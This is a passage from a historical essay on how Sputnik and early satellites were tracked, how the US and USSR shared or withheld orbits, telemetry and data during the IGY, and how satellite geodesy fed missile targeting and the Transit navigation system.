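The political leaders seem to have expected even less. Khrushchev went calmly to bed, and Boris Rauschenbakh, a former colleague of Korolev's, told Harford that the leadership thought of it as "just another Korolev rocket launch". The TASS announcement did not connect the satellite with the missile that TASS had described in August, although it was an obvious place to do so if Khrushchev had planned Sputnik as proof of that missile. The military demonstration was therefore probably unintended on 4 October, but it suited a government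 that had just tried to convince the world it had an ICBM.

Sputnik's propaganda effect was unintended at first, but Khrushchev soon sought to repeat it. He told Korolev that he had never expected him to beat the Americans, and asked for something new in time for the fortieth anniversary of the revolution, a month away. The result was Sputnik 2, which carried the dog Laika. In July 1959 the United States Information Agency, which studied opinion abroad, reported that people everywhere tended to equate success in space with military power, and that the Soviet Union was exploiting this vigorously in its propaganda and diplomacy. The agency may have exaggerated the effect of Soviet propaganda, since its job was to compete with it.

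Secrecy about the launcher helped the Soviet government, because outsiders could see that the rocket was powerful but not that its warheads had broken up or that it would have so few launch pads. This exaggerated impression of Soviet strength also encouraged the West to arm. The American diplomat George Kennan, whose memoirs Harford quotes, recalled with dismay that Sputnik led Western alarmists to demand immensely expensive crash programmes and gave effective arguments to those who wanted more nuclear weapons.

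## Sharing orbits, radio signals and scientific results

Outsiders could follow Sputnik 1 without Soviet help, but they needed help to learn much else from it. The IGY's scientists had agreed to share their observations, which for a satellite could mean any of four things:

- letting others hear the signal, by transmitting on a frequency their receivers can pick up;
- publishing the orbit, either as observed positions or as orbital elements;
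- giving out the key to the telemetry, so that anyone who records the signal can turn it into measurements;
- depositing results in an archive, either as raw recordings or as the figures that scientists work out from them.

### How Minitrack worked

John Mengel, who ran radio tracking for Vanguard, compared finding a satellite to finding a golf ball dropped from a jet flying at 60,000 feet at the speed of sound. According to the website American Spacecraft, most upper-air scientists advised the Naval Research Laboratory to use telescopes. Richard Tousey, a physicist at the laboratory, calculated that the satellite would be visible through a telescope, but that a telescope had only about one chance in a million of finding it unaided. Telescopes also needed clear skies and could pick up a satellite only around dusk and dawn.

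Mengel's team therefore put a small radio transmitter in the satellite. In its final form it weighed 13 ounces, had an output of a hundredth of a watt at 108 megahertz (MHz), and would last ten to fourteen days. On the ground, Minitrack stations received the signal with pairs of antennas. If a satellite is directly overhead, its radio waves reach both antennas of a pair at the same moment. If it is off to one side, the waves travel further to one antenna than to the other, and the two signals arrive out of step. The difference, counted in cycles, is

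n = (d/λ) sin θ

where d is the distance between the antennas, λ is the wavelength, and θ is the satellite's angle from the vertical, measured along the line of the pair.

At 108 MHz the wavelength is 2.8 metres. Minitrack's widest pairs of antennas were 500 feet apart, or about 55 wavelengths, so near the zenith a movement of one degree changes the phase difference between their signals by almost a whole cycle. An instrument that can measure a hundredth of a cycle can therefore measure the angle to about a hundredth of a degree. But it cannot measure the number of whole cycles, so each reading fits many possible directions. Closer pairs, 64 and 12 feet apart, gave coarser readings that fitted fewer directions, and these showed which of the precise directions was right.

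One row of antennas ran north to south and another east to west. Each row measured one angle to the satellite, and the two angles together gave its direction but not its distance. Because a satellite in free fall can follow only certain paths, a computer could work out the orbit from directions measured at several stations. IBM won the contract to compute the orbits with a bid of $900,000. Its machine in Washington usually needed seven to nine hours after a launch to produce a reliable orbit.

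Each station covered a fan of sky 100 degrees from north to south but only 10 from east to west. To detect satellites crossing from the west, the laboratory placed stations in a line at Fort Stewart in Georgia, Havana, Quito, Lima, Antofagasta and Santiago, with another at San Diego. Mengel expected this line to detect 90% of passes above 300 miles. There were also stations at Woomera in Australia, near Johannesburg, and at Blossom Point in Maryland, where the operators trained. Three more, on islands off Florida and in the Caribbean, tracked the rocket during launch.

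Military organisations ran much of the network, although it served a scientific programme. The US Army operated the five Latin American stations with help from local scientists, and an Australian defence agency ran the station at Woomera.

### Sputnik on other frequencies

In 1956 CSAGI adopted 108 MHz as the standard radio frequency for all IGY satellites. Bulkeley finds that the Americans had already chosen this frequency for their own satellite when they proposed it at Barcelona, where Bardin's small Soviet delegation was in no position to comment. The Soviet side had thus hardly agreed to the standard it later ignored. *Signals from Outer Space*, an article from the US National Security Agency, gives the frequencies of both Sputnik 1 and Sputnik 2 as 20.005 and 40.002 MHz.

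The frequencies surprised the Americans at the Washington conference, although Bardin had sent them six weeks earlier in a letter to Berkner dated 16 August 1957. Bulkeley found that the letter reached Washington but nobody passed it to the satellite panel. He could not discover why. A copy also went to the Royal Society in London, and British scientists tried to alert their American colleagues before the end of August. The IGY's manual on rockets and satellites later reprinted all the other Soviet satellite information sent out before the launch, but omitted this letter, perhaps because it was embarrassing.

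Some American scientists thought the Soviet Union chose its frequencies for propaganda, since amateurs around the world could hear them. Others thought it had no receivers for 108 MHz. NASA's historians prefer a third explanation, that the lower frequencies suited the satellite's orbit and scientific purpose. The ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, disturbs radio waves roughly in proportion to 1/f², where f is the frequency. The effect is about seven times as strong at 40 MHz as at 108 MHz, which helps scientists study the ionosphere but makes precise tracking harder.

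The first and third theories are compatible. *Communicating Science in the Sputnik Era* (Walsh, 2001) quotes the log that Van Allen kept that night aboard a US Navy ship bound for the Antarctic. Van Allen called the frequencies a very sensible choice, both for studying the ionosphere and for interesting amateurs. Korolev also relied on amateurs for tracking.

Newell had told the conference that adapting the Minitrack stations would take several months, but the work took about two weeks. The laboratory sent special receivers by air. It had direct lines only to Fort Stewart and Antofagasta, so it sent instructions to the other stations by commercial cable, telephone and amateur radio.

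At Lima the crew mounted two 40 MHz antennas on wooden supports above the existing ones, without the proper connectors, and first tracked Sputnik on 11 October. Then the frequency counter broke down. Finding the faulty part took about eight hours, and when the satellite next passed over, someone had to hold down a safety switch with a screwdriver. By the time Sputnik's transmitters failed, 23 days after launch, five of the stations could track it at least roughly and were ready for Sputnik 2.

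In the meantime, amateurs helped track the satellite. On the night of the launch, the American IGY committee asked the 70,000 members of the American Radio Relay League for reports. By eight the next morning, Porter, Berkner and others had used these to work out an orbit and had told the press where the satellite was.

### Moonwatch and the Baker-Nunn cameras

Fred Whipple, who directed the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory in Massachusetts, organised the optical tracking. He wanted amateurs to find each satellite and professionals to photograph it. Some of his colleagues doubted that enough amateurs would volunteer, but the amateur programme, Project Moonwatch, eventually had about 8,000 members in 250 teams, 126 of them in the United States. The volunteers watched with binoculars and small telescopes and reported to the observatory, which told others where to look.

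The professionals used the Baker-Nunn camera, a large photographic telescope named after its two designers. It photographed a satellite against the stars while a precise clock recorded the time. Astronomers know the positions of the stars, so they could measure the satellite's direction from the picture. Besides the three stations in the United States, *A Glimpse of International Cooperation in Astrophysical Sciences in India* (Sagar, 2023) lists cameras in Argentina, Australia, Curaçao, India, Iran, Japan, Peru, South Africa and Spain. Only Woomera had both a camera and a Minitrack station. Minitrack needed flat ground away from electrical noise, and such sites did not always have the clear skies that the cameras needed. The skies over the Minitrack station in Ecuador, for example, were usually cloudy.

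The cameras were late, and the only one in existence when Sputnik went up was in pieces at a factory in California. That October, Porter's panel discussed cancelling the programme because the full network would not be working until a few months before the IGY ended. The network was complete in June 1958.

The first confirmed sightings of Sputnik were actually of the empty central section of its R-7 rocket, which was following the satellite around the Earth. Moonwatch teams in Sydney and Woomera saw it on 8 October, and a team in New Haven, Connecticut, saw it on 10 October. The first Baker-Nunn camera photographed it from the factory on 17 October. Anyone could watch this largest part of the secret missile cross the sky, and the Smithsonian thought even a cheap Brownie camera could have photographed it.

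Observers were better at measuring an object's position than at identifying the object. Nobody saw the satellite itself at first, so Whipple concluded that its builders had painted it black. But Anatoly Blagonravov, who led the Soviet delegation in Washington, had told the conference on 5 October that the builders had polished it to make it easier to see.

### Publishing the orbit

Three days before that announcement, working groups at the Washington conference were still discussing what the two countries should tell each other. One group recommended that both quickly distribute information about their satellites' orbits, sending single observations until an orbit was established and orbital elements after that. The United States would send its data to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Soviet Union would send its own to Whipple's observatory, and both would also use an international network.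 The members approved this unanimously, but it was only a recommendation.

The first Soviet orbital figures were rough. Van Allen copied them into his log as they reached his ship: a tilt of 65 degrees, a period of 1 hour 35 minutes, and a height of 900 kilometres. He added a question mark because he could not tell from the report whether the height was for the highest or the lowest point of the orbit. The real period was about 96.2 minutes. The error of 1.2 minutes would accumulate with every circuit, so after a day a prediction based on the Soviet figure would be more than a quarter of an hour out.

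This mattered less than it might have, because trackers could correct the figures themselves. American mathematicians soon used data from Minitrack, amateurs and visual observers to predict Sputnik's path days in advance. Others worked out the orbit from the Doppler shift, the change in the signal's frequency as the satellite passed. Sputnik 1 stayed in orbit for more than two months after its transmitters failed, until 4 January 1958.

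The Soviet government could withhold information about the launch much more easily. Another working group proposed that countries exchange a form within two weeks of each research rocket flight during the IGY, giving the type of rocket, the time and place of launch, the instruments and the first results. The Soviet delegate, A. M. Kasatkin, took a day to consider this, then agreed to complete the form for weather rockets. For the larger geophysical rockets, he offered information only on the experiments and their containers. Foreign trackers could not work out the rest from orbital observations because these rockets never entered orbit.

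### The key to the telemetry

A British delegate, W. T. Blackband, asked both countries how many telemetry channels their satellites would have, what each one carried, and how to convert a recorded signal into a value. Listeners would need these details to read the telemetry. The Soviet delegates replied with the frequencies of the first satellite and asked for "detailed and specific reasons" for any recommendation. The conference then called an exchange of technical data "highly desirable" but left each country to make its own proposals, and did not require anyone to publish the information needed to decode the signals.

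A listener could learn some things about a satellite from its signal and public announcements. Van Allen heard that Sputnik's signal was strong, and knew from the Soviet announcement that it weighed 184 pounds. He assumed that 150 pounds of this was batteries, estimated how much power the transmitter used, and concluded that it would last about two weeks. It lasted just over three weeks. He could not have worked out measurements of radiation or magnetism this way.

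The American committee had promised in 1955 to give other nations "complete information about the orbiting vehicle and its instrumentation". It came closer to keeping this promise for the satellite than for the rocket. In early 1958 Time contrasted Sputnik 2, whose instruments had used a secret code, with Explorer 1, whose code was public. The public code let others read Explorer's measurements, though it did not necessarily explain the equipment that produced them. Amateurs and professional stations around the world recorded the signals and sent in their results. But Van Allen recalled in 2000 that American scientists had faced strict limits on discussing the performance of their rockets and "the telemetry and electronics involved".

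The Soviet Union depended much more than the United States on foreign recordings, especially from the southern hemisphere, yet it gave foreigners less reason to make them. Explorer 1 could send its data only when it was near one of 16 ground stations, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2026), but the United States had stations on several continents. Even before Sputnik 1 was launched, Poloskov had said he hoped the Vanguard stations would record the satellite's data and send them to Moscow.

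In January 1958 an IGY working group listed rockets, instruments and solar power supplies that the two countries might swap, but Van Allen never heard of any exchange taking place.

Walsh also repeats a story about Herbert Friedman of the Naval Research Laboratory, who visited Leningrad in November 1957. At a trade fair he saw a model of Sputnik 2 and noted the numbers on its Geiger tubes, which detect radiation. The next day he found the same type of tube in a shop that supplied schools and bought two for a rouble. Back home, a naval intelligence agent told him that the CIA had learned nothing about the satellite, then borrowed the tubes. If the story is accurate, anyone could buy part of the instrument, although the information needed to interpret its readings remained secret.

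### Sputnik 2 over Australia

Sputnik 2 shows how this secrecy could hinder research. Besides the dog Laika, it carried a Geiger counter from Sergei Vernov, a cosmic-ray physicist at Moscow State University. Its altitude ranged from about 225 to 1,670 kilometres. At its highest, over Australia, it passed through the belts of trapped radiation that Van Allen would announce the following May, but the Soviet Union had no station there to record the counter's readings.

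Baker and Panasyuk report in *Discovering Earth's radiation belts* (2017) that Australian scientists recorded the signal on these high passes and asked the Soviet side for the code needed to interpret it. The Soviet side refused, then demanded the recordings, and the Australians refused in turn. As a result, neither the Australians nor Vernov's team could read the data in those recordings.

Panasyuk, who worked at Vernov's university, tells the story with Baker, so it does not come only from the West. They blame the "total secrecy" of Soviet science but give no dates for the two refusals. Other versions are less complete. NASA's Goddard centre mentions only the Soviet refusal, which makes the failure look more one-sided.

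According to RussianSpaceWeb, Soviet stations held 150 sessions with the satellite but recovered only nine fragments of telemetry from its solar sensor, each two or three minutes long. The data showed radiation rising and falling but were too patchy for a complete picture. This supports the view that Soviet scientists needed foreign recordings, although it does not confirm what they and the Australians said to each other.

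Secrecy was not the only reason Vernov missed the belts. On 7 November his counter recorded more radiation than he expected, and he attributed the excess to a recent small solar flare. Baker and Panasyuk think the satellite had probably passed through part of the outer belt. If so, Vernov already had some evidence of the belts and misread it. High readings above Australia on repeated passes would have been harder to attribute to one flare.

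The Australian recordings might still have confused Vernov. Time's *Reach into Space* raised the possibility that radiation had overwhelmed the Sputniks' counters and that Soviet scientists had not understood why the readings stopped. Radiation did overwhelm Explorer 1's counter, and Van Allen's team had to test a similar one with X-rays before they could explain what had happened. The recordings would have improved Vernov's chances of making the discovery first, but not guaranteed it. Van Allen, who had a stake in the question, did not attribute his group's priority to the American advantage in foreign recordings.

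The Soviet scientists were more forthcoming about their next satellite, Sputnik 3. In 1959 an Australian group published radiation readings from it in *Nature*. *Radiation Observations with Satellite 1958δ Over Australia* (Herz, Ogilvie and Olley, 1959) cites information that Vernov's colleague Aleksandr Chudakov had circulated privately. This suggests that Soviet scientists had helped foreigners interpret the satellite's readings, at least informally. Sputnik 3 carried a tape recorder, which should have reduced the need for foreign stations by storing readings until the satellite was back over Soviet territory. According to NASA, the recorder failed soon after launch, and the readings from critical parts of the orbit were lost.

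### The dispute in Moscow

While these satellites were flying, the IGY's organisers were still trying to agree on rules for their data. In January 1958 Archibald Day, the British coordinator of the programme, went to Moscow to settle what he should write in the guide to the IGY's archives. The Soviet committee discussed its revisions with him, then sent a further version and told him it would stick to that. Day accepted what he called "the two programme principle", meaning that the two countries would follow different rules. He was still asking for amendments in April.

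CSAGI held its last assembly in Moscow that summer, with about 220 foreign delegates. Newell chaired a group that tried again to agree on rules for rockets and satellites. He told the closing session that the existing agreements were too general to work and that the group had failed to agree on more detailed ones.

The delegates never settled whether scientists who recorded another country's satellite, as in Australia, had to send that country the unprocessed recording, and if so, when. Soviet scientists had more to gain from a strict rule because they needed data from abroad, while the Americans had their own stations and would have been sending Moscow tapes that they themselves could not read. A fair exchange might have been the recording for the key to decoding it, but the delegates did not agree on one. The final text came out in 1959, after the IGY had ended, and still reflected the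 disagreement. COSPAR was left to draw up later rules.

### What reached the World Data Centres

The IGY's archives, the World Data Centres, were supposed to give scientists everywhere access to its observations. Centre A was in the United States and Centre B in the Soviet Union, and each was to send copies of its data to the other. The organisers had asked for much less data from rocket research than from most other fields. In Washington they let whoever had launched a rocket decide whether to share its raw data, and expected processed results to appear in journals as usual.

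Centre B did not start work until 1958. That March, Soviet oceanographers discussed whether they had to share all their data with foreigners or only what they had collected for the IGY. They decided to keep everything at the centre but to handle the IGY data separately, so that only those data would go abroad. A government could therefore meet its obligations in full and still choose what to share, by deciding which measurements belonged to the IGY.

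Soviet scientists shared a great deal in other fields. A survey for the American committee in May 1959 described the flow of their data as considerable, and above the world average in several sciences. It was weaker for glaciers and the aurora, and unsatisfactory for rockets and satellites. Centre B's 1960 tally of all the data it had sent and received listed nothing for rockets and satellites, although they were among its responsibilities. Bulkeley calls this astonishing. The tally's having no entries for satellite data received also suggests that the centre had obtained none from the United States, or at least had not recorded any.

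Foreign scientists learned more from meetings and journals than from the archive. Participants presented 77 papers at the Moscow assembly, including the first reviews of results from both countries' satellites. Van Allen expected secrecy when he visited Moscow in 1959, but found that he "couldn't get them to stop talking". Yuri Galperin, who had helped develop an experiment for Sputnik 3, told Walsh that Soviet physicists could freely publish physical results that had nothing to do with weapons.

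The conclusions these scientists shared were valuable, but others still needed the telemetry code to check them against the original signals or look for something the first team had missed. On 18 May 1960 Van Allen sent Sedov a telegram asking for the newest Sputnik's code and offering his own tape recording in return.

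## The shape of the Earth and the aiming of missiles

A government could keep its telemetry code secret, but anyone could measure its satellite's orbit, which also contained scientific information. The Earth is not a perfect sphere, so its gravity pulls satellites slightly off the paths they would follow around one. Observers could learn about the Earth's shape by tracking a satellite for a few weeks. Geophysicists had been studying that shape since Newton's time. By 1957 the armed services were interested too, because they needed to know how far apart the continents were before they could aim missiles from one to another.

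### Separate surveys and missed targets

Geodesy is the science of the Earth's size, shape and gravity, and of the exact positions of points on its surface. Surveyors traditionally mapped a country by measuring a network of lines and angles between hilltops. They fitted the network to an ellipsoid, a slightly flattened ball, and fixed it at a single point. This framework is called a datum. Surveyors extended the North American datum, for example, from one point at Meade's Ranch in Kansas (Cloud, 2000, *Crossing the Olentangy River*).

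Distances within one datum were reliable, but surveyors could not take sightings across an ocean. National Geographic's *How the U.S. Air Force Mapped the World* (2017) explains that this left each continent with an isolated network. The latitude and longitude of a town in Kansas referred to a different ellipsoid from those of a town in Russia, and nobody knew exactly how the two ellipsoids fitted together.

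Observing the stars from both places did not solve the problem. An astronomer measures a star's height from the vertical shown by a plumb line, but mountains and dense rock pull the line slightly to one side. A deflection of one second of arc (1/3,600 of a degree) puts the calculated position off by about 31 metres, and ten seconds puts it off by about 300 metres.

A missile's guidance system steers towards a point at a calculated distance and direction from the launch site. If the target is 500 metres further away than calculated, a missile that flies perfectly will land 500 metres short. Cloud complains that the best-known history of missile accuracy deals almost entirely with guidance instruments and leaves out the problem of determining the target's position relative to the launch site.

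If a missile's own typical error is s and the survey error is an independent g, the typical miss is about √(s² + g²). The R-7 was accurate to 2.5 kilometres at best, so a survey error of 1 kilometre would have increased its typical miss only to about 2.7 kilometres. For a missile accurate to 500 metres, the same survey error would have more than doubled the miss, to 1.1 kilometres. Geodesy therefore mattered less for the first ICBMs, with their huge warheads, than for the more accurate missiles that followed. Firing more missiles could not correct a survey error, because the error shifted all of them in the same direction.

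According to an official text released by the CIA, the US Air Force developed its World Geodetic System to place launch sites and targets in a common frame of reference. Satellites were well suited to this because they orbit the Earth's centre and pass over every continent's network. An annex to NSC 5520, a 1955 National Security Council paper, had already listed the relative positions of continents among the things a small satellite could help measure.

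### How an orbit reveals the bulge

The Earth's spin makes it bulge at the equator. Its flattening, f, is the difference between the equatorial and polar radii, divided by the equatorial radius. The difference is about 21 kilometres, so f is roughly 1/300.

When a satellite is north of the equator, the bulge pulls it slightly southward, and when it is south of the equator, slightly northward. One might expect this to tip the orbit towards the equator, but an orbiting satellite behaves like a spinning top. The tilt of its orbit stays nearly the same while the plane of the orbit slowly swings around the Earth's axis. The main part of this motion is

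dΩ/dt = −(3/2) J₂ (R/p)² n cos i

where:

- Ω is the direction of the point where the satellite crosses the equator going north, measured as an angle along the equator from a direction fixed in space;
- t is time, so dΩ/dt is the rate at which this crossing point moves;
- J₂ is a number that measures how much the bulge alters the Earth's gravity;
- R is the Earth's equatorial radius, 6,378 kilometres;
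- p is a(1 − e²), where a is half the long axis of the orbit and e is its eccentricity, which is zero for a circle;
- n is the satellite's average angular speed around the Earth;
- i is the tilt of the orbit to the equator.

For Sputnik 1's orbit of 228 by 947 kilometres, a is about 6,966 kilometres, e about 0.052 and p about 6,947 kilometres. The satellite completed about 15 circuits a day, so n was about 5,390 degrees a day. Taking i as 65 degrees and J₂ as 0.001083, the orbital plane's rate of rotation comes to −3.1 degrees a day. The minus sign means that the plane moved westward.

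If J₂ were 1% smaller, the plane would turn 0.031 degrees less each day. After a month the difference would be nearly one degree, or about 100 kilometres along the equator. *The Contribution of Observations of Satellites* (Cook, 1963), a review by a physicist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reports that Minitrack could measure a satellite's direction to about 2 minutes of arc. At a distance of 1,000 kilometres, that is about 600 metres. Observers with much simpler equipment could also detect the difference if they watched for long enough.

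Observers needed to know the orbit's tilt, i, accurately. For an orbit like Sputnik's, an error of about a quarter of a degree in i changes the calculated J₂ by 1%, so the rounded figure of 65 degrees in the Soviet announcement was too imprecise. They also had to allow for air drag, which gradually shrinks the orbit and changes n and p.

Military planners had another use for the same formula. To keep the orbit of RAND's proposed reconnaissance satellite in step with the Sun, its designers had to choose a tilt at which the Earth's bulge would turn the orbital plane eastward by just under one degree a day.

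### A smaller bulge and a slight pear shape

Before satellites, geodesists commonly used an international ellipsoid with a flattening of 1/297, equivalent to a J₂ of about 0.001092. This figure came from ground measurements, but gravity was difficult to measure at sea. Cook notes that very few measurements had been made over the oceans, which cover about three-quarters of the Earth.

Desmond King-Hele and Robert Merson used the Sputniks to revise the figure in 1958. They worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, where King-Hele spent 40 years, according to the Royal Society's *Dr Desmond King-Hele FRS*. The plane of Sputnik 2's orbit turned noticeably more slowly than the ground measurements predicted. Emil Buchar and his colleagues in Czechoslovakia found the same. Cook combined the satellite observations with gravity data and calculated a J₂ of about 0.001083, roughly 0.8%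 below the old value.

One satellite alone could not settle the figure, because smaller irregularities in the Earth's gravity also turn the orbit. Their effect depends on the orbit's tilt, so King-Hele and Merson compared Sputnik 2 (tilted at 65 degrees) with Vanguard 1 (34 degrees) and Explorer 4 (50 degrees). In 1959 they gave J₂ as 0.0010830, with an uncertainty of 0.0000002. Cook's review gives the matching flattening as 1/298.2. The poles were therefore about 85 metres further from the Earth's centre, relative to the equator, than the old ellipsoid implied. Within two years of Sputnik 1, satellites had allowed the flattening to be measured about twenty times more accurately than surface gravity measurements could.

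Cook calculated that the Earth's flattening would be 1/299.7 if its interior could flow freely like a liquid. The real bulge is about 107 metres larger than this figure implies, so the rocks inside must be strong enough to support part of it.

The revision also affected missiles, because the Earth's bulge changes the pull on them by very roughly 0.01 to 0.02 metres per second squared. An error of 0.8% in that change, acting throughout the 28-minute fall of a missile with a range of 8,000 kilometres, would move the point of impact by 100 to 250 metres. This was much less than the R-7's own error, so in 1958 the new value of J₂ was probably more useful to geophysicists than to anyone aiming a missile.

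The next discovery was that the Earth's northern and southern hemispheres do not match. John O'Keefe, Ann Eckels and R. K. Squires made it with Vanguard 1, which flew high enough to avoid most of the drag that had disturbed the Sputniks. O'Keefe had come to NASA from the US Army Map Service. Time's *Science* pages credited Eckels with noticing the first sign of the difference in the summer of 1958. Over the satellite's first 240 days, the eccentricity of its orbit rose and fell in a regular cycle. The lowest point of the orbit moves slowly around the Earth, spending some weeks over the northern hemisphere and some over the southern. If the two hemispheres had matched, the eccentricity would not have changed in this way.

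Geodesists describe this difference between the hemispheres with another number, J₃. Cook's average of several later estimates is −0.0000024. Multiplying its magnitude by the Earth's radius gives about 15 metres, so sea level is that much higher at the North Pole than on a symmetrical ellipsoid, and that much lower at the South Pole. Newspapers called this a pear shape, although an accurate model of the Earth 1 metre across would differ from the symmetrical shape by only about a thousandth of a millimetre at each pole.

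### Who did the work and who paid for it

The Army Map Service was part of the American satellite project from the start. According to NASA's summary, the Naval Research Laboratory's 1955 proposal put the Map Service in charge of geodetic measurements and of supplying optical tracking instruments. The Map Service then worked with the Army's engineers and Signal Corps to build most of the Minitrack network. According to American Spacecraft, staff of the Inter-American Geodetic Survey helped Vanguard's managers look for sites on a tour of seventeen Latin American countries in the spring of 1956. A separate group of Vanguard mathematicians and astronomers was responsible for extracting geodetic information from the orbits.

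The work suited a mapping agency because observers need to know their station's position before they can calculate a satellite's orbit from its direction. Once they know the orbit well, they can reverse the calculation to correct the station's position. A worldwide network of tracking stations could therefore also connect the continents' surveys.

By then the military had been funding geodesy for a decade. Cloud describes a group at Ohio State University, founded in 1947, as the most important in the world from about 1950 to 1970. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies paid for almost all of its work, and it also received captured material. In November 1944 the US Army had sent Major Floyd Hough and a few dozen men and women to Europe to look for German maps and optical equipment. They found truckloads, including German and Russian surveys made across Eurasia to plan the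 Trans-Siberian railway. The surveys gave American analysts accurate positions in the Soviet Union, which they could not visit.

British work also depended on the state, since the Royal Aircraft Establishment was the government's centre for research on military aircraft. The US Navy followed the results closely. Its Office of Naval Research had a science liaison officer in London, George Sponsler, who described the British methods for American physicists. His *Sputniks over Britain* begins with a BBC listening station south of London, which recorded Sputnik 1 at a quarter past midnight on 5 October 1957.

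### Two physicists and a tape recorder

The Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, in Maryland, designed anti-aircraft missiles for the Navy. On the Monday after that launch, its staff discussed Sputnik over lunch and were surprised that nobody there seemed to have tried to pick up the signal. George Weiffenbach had a good 20 MHz receiver for his doctoral research, and by late afternoon he and William Guier were listening to the satellite with two feet of wire as an aerial. Guier and Weiffenbach recall in *Genesis of Satellite Navigation* that Guier went home to fetch his new hi-fi tape recorder.

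They noticed the Doppler shift in the signal, whose pitch fell as the satellite went past. If r is the distance from the satellite to the receiver, f is the transmitted frequency and c is the speed of light, the shift is

Δf = −(f/c) dr/dt

During a pass, the tone in their receiver dropped from about 1,500 to about 500 hertz, a shift of 500 hertz either side of the midpoint. At 20 MHz, that shift means a speed of 7.5 kilometres per second, about right for an object in low orbit.

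The pair could also estimate the satellite's distance, using the laboratory's existing method for measuring how closely a missile passed its target. The pitch falls fastest at closest approach, at a rate of fv²/(cd), where f is the transmitted frequency, v the satellite's speed, c the speed of light and d the distance. At 7.5 kilometres per second, the pitch falls by 7.5 hertz per second if the satellite passes 500 kilometres away, and by half that if it passes 1,000 kilometres away.

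Over the following months they worked out how to calculate the whole orbit from one pass. This meant finding nine unknowns: six numbers for the orbit, two for the transmitter's frequency and its drift, and one for the effect of the ionosphere. Guier had learned to use electronic computers in 1951–52 while working on simulations of the hydrogen bomb, and the laboratory's director paid for time on its new Univac.

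In *The Transit Satellite Geodesy Program*, Yionoulis quotes a colleague, Robert Newton, as saying that everyone else who tried the problem got the theory wrong, and that one satellite pass gave as good an orbit as all other tracking data up to that time. Newton worked at the same laboratory, so he was not a neutral judge. Guier and Weiffenbach put their success down partly to luck, because they had only the Doppler shift and had to get everything they could out of it, while the official tracking programmes had chosen to measure angles.

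### From Sputnik to Polaris

On 17 March 1958, the day Vanguard 1 reached orbit, Frank McClure, who led the laboratory's research centre, called the two men into his office and had them close the door. He asked whether they could reverse the problem and find the receiver's position from a satellite whose orbit they knew. The reversed problem would be easier because two numbers for position would replace the six for the orbit, leaving five unknowns, or only three if the satellite sent two very stable frequencies. Their first simulations gave an accuracy they found unbelievable.

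McClure had been working part-time at the Navy office developing Polaris, a ballistic missile for submarines. Before it could aim, a submarine in mid-ocean had to know its own position, ideally to within a few hundred feet, because any error would carry over directly to where the missile landed. One way to find its position was to map the seabed with sonar, but the sound would have given the submarine away. Another method required a three-foot dish above the water, which radar could easily detect. A Doppler receiver needed only a simple aerial and sent out no signal.

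McClure and his friend Richard Kershner designed the essentials of the system, called Transit, over a weekend. *An Overview of Transit Development* (1998) says that the laboratory defined the system and delivered a 50-page proposal to the Navy in about 17 days. Kershner recalls in *Navigation Satellites* that early money came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency.

The Navy asked for an accuracy of 926 metres at first and set 185 metres as the eventual goal. Yionoulis gives enough figures for a rough error budget of the early system:

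| Source of error | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Gravity and station positions, with an orbit fitted to a day's tracking | up to 1 km |
| Gravity and station positions, with an orbit predicted in advance | up to 2 km |
| Lower atmosphere, before correction | 20 to 100 m in the distance to the satellite |
| Ionosphere, after comparing two frequencies | less than 10 m |

Submarines had to rely on predicted orbits, which gave the largest error, more than twice what the Navy would accept. The electronics were already good enough, but the main problem was that nobody knew the Earth's gravity or the positions of the tracking stations well enough to predict where a satellite would be.

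The laboratory therefore started its own geodesy programme in 1959. It set up 13 tracking stations, from Greenland to Antarctica, and used satellites in orbits tilted at different angles. By the mid-1960s each calculation involved 500 to 600 unknowns and took about 50 hours on the laboratory's main computer, which was available only at night and on weekends. Better gravity models reduced Transit's error to 99 metres and then, in 1967, to 25 metres.

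### What stayed secret

Much of this work appeared in ordinary scientific journals. Guier and Weiffenbach published their analysis of Doppler signals in *Nature* in 1958. In 1962 Newton used a Transit satellite to show that the equator is slightly oval, and published the result in the *Journal of Geophysical Research*. Imre Izsak of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory found the same thing from camera observations at almost the same time, so classifying Newton's figures would have protected very little.

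Transit itself was more sensitive. The government classified it in 1964 and declassified it in 1967, according to Penn State's *Satellite Positioning*, after which civilians used it widely. The military datums stayed secret for longer. Cloud lists the World Geodetic System of 1972 as a major classified programme, alongside the Corona reconnaissance satellites. The owner of such a datum can convert positions from one country's survey to another's, which is not possible with J₂ and J₃ alone.

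The armed services also had good reason to keep secret the exact coordinates of launch sites and targets, and detailed gravity readings around the launch sites. Such readings show how far the local plumb line is deflected, and Cloud calls correcting for this deflection indispensable for aiming ICBMs. The published gravity figures described the whole Earth and were too coarse for that correction.

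The division was not complete. In 1961 the geophysicist William Kaula openly published corrections to the datums of the Americas, South Africa and Australia, worked out from 385 days of Minitrack observations of Vanguard 1. Cook thought only two or three of these corrections were large enough to be meaningful. So an outsider could begin to connect the continents with public data, though not very accurately.

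### How far targeting drove the science

Cloud argues that progress in the earth sciences was inseparable from the aims of the military and intelligence agencies during the Cold War, and that secrecy has hidden how closely the two were linked. He is persuasive about the funding and the institutions. Before the Cold War, he writes, every country gained more than it lost by sharing surveys, and geodesy could advance only through cooperation. The Ohio State group instead did much of its work in secret and disguised where its results came from.

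The end of the Transit geodesy programme supports him. The 1967 gravity model was much better than the Navy required, and Yionoulis writes that the laboratory could no longer justify looking for improvements. Geophysicists still had many questions about the Earth's gravity, but the military requirement had determined how far this programme went. NASA, which had begun its own geodetic satellite programme in 1964, continued the research.

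The argument is weaker for the first discoveries. Buchar's group in Czechoslovakia and King-Hele's in England both found the smaller bulge, and Cook says that most of the important early results needed only fairly simple observations from a single site. Scientists also had sound reasons of their own for making these observations. American Spacecraft's *Deepening Perspective* counts the new view of the Earth as a whole among the most important contributions of rockets and satellites to science, because researchers on the ground had been too close to their subject. Cook was interested in what J₂ could show about the Earth's interior and the Moon's motion.

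The people working on Transit also did not know in advance what they would find. Guier and Weiffenbach expected that measuring the Earth's gravity would take a major effort, but the size and complexity of its irregularities surprised them. They had started listening to Sputnik out of curiosity, and had been analysing its signals for months before McClure told them how the Navy could use the method.

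## The radiation belts and the secret nuclear tests of Project Argus

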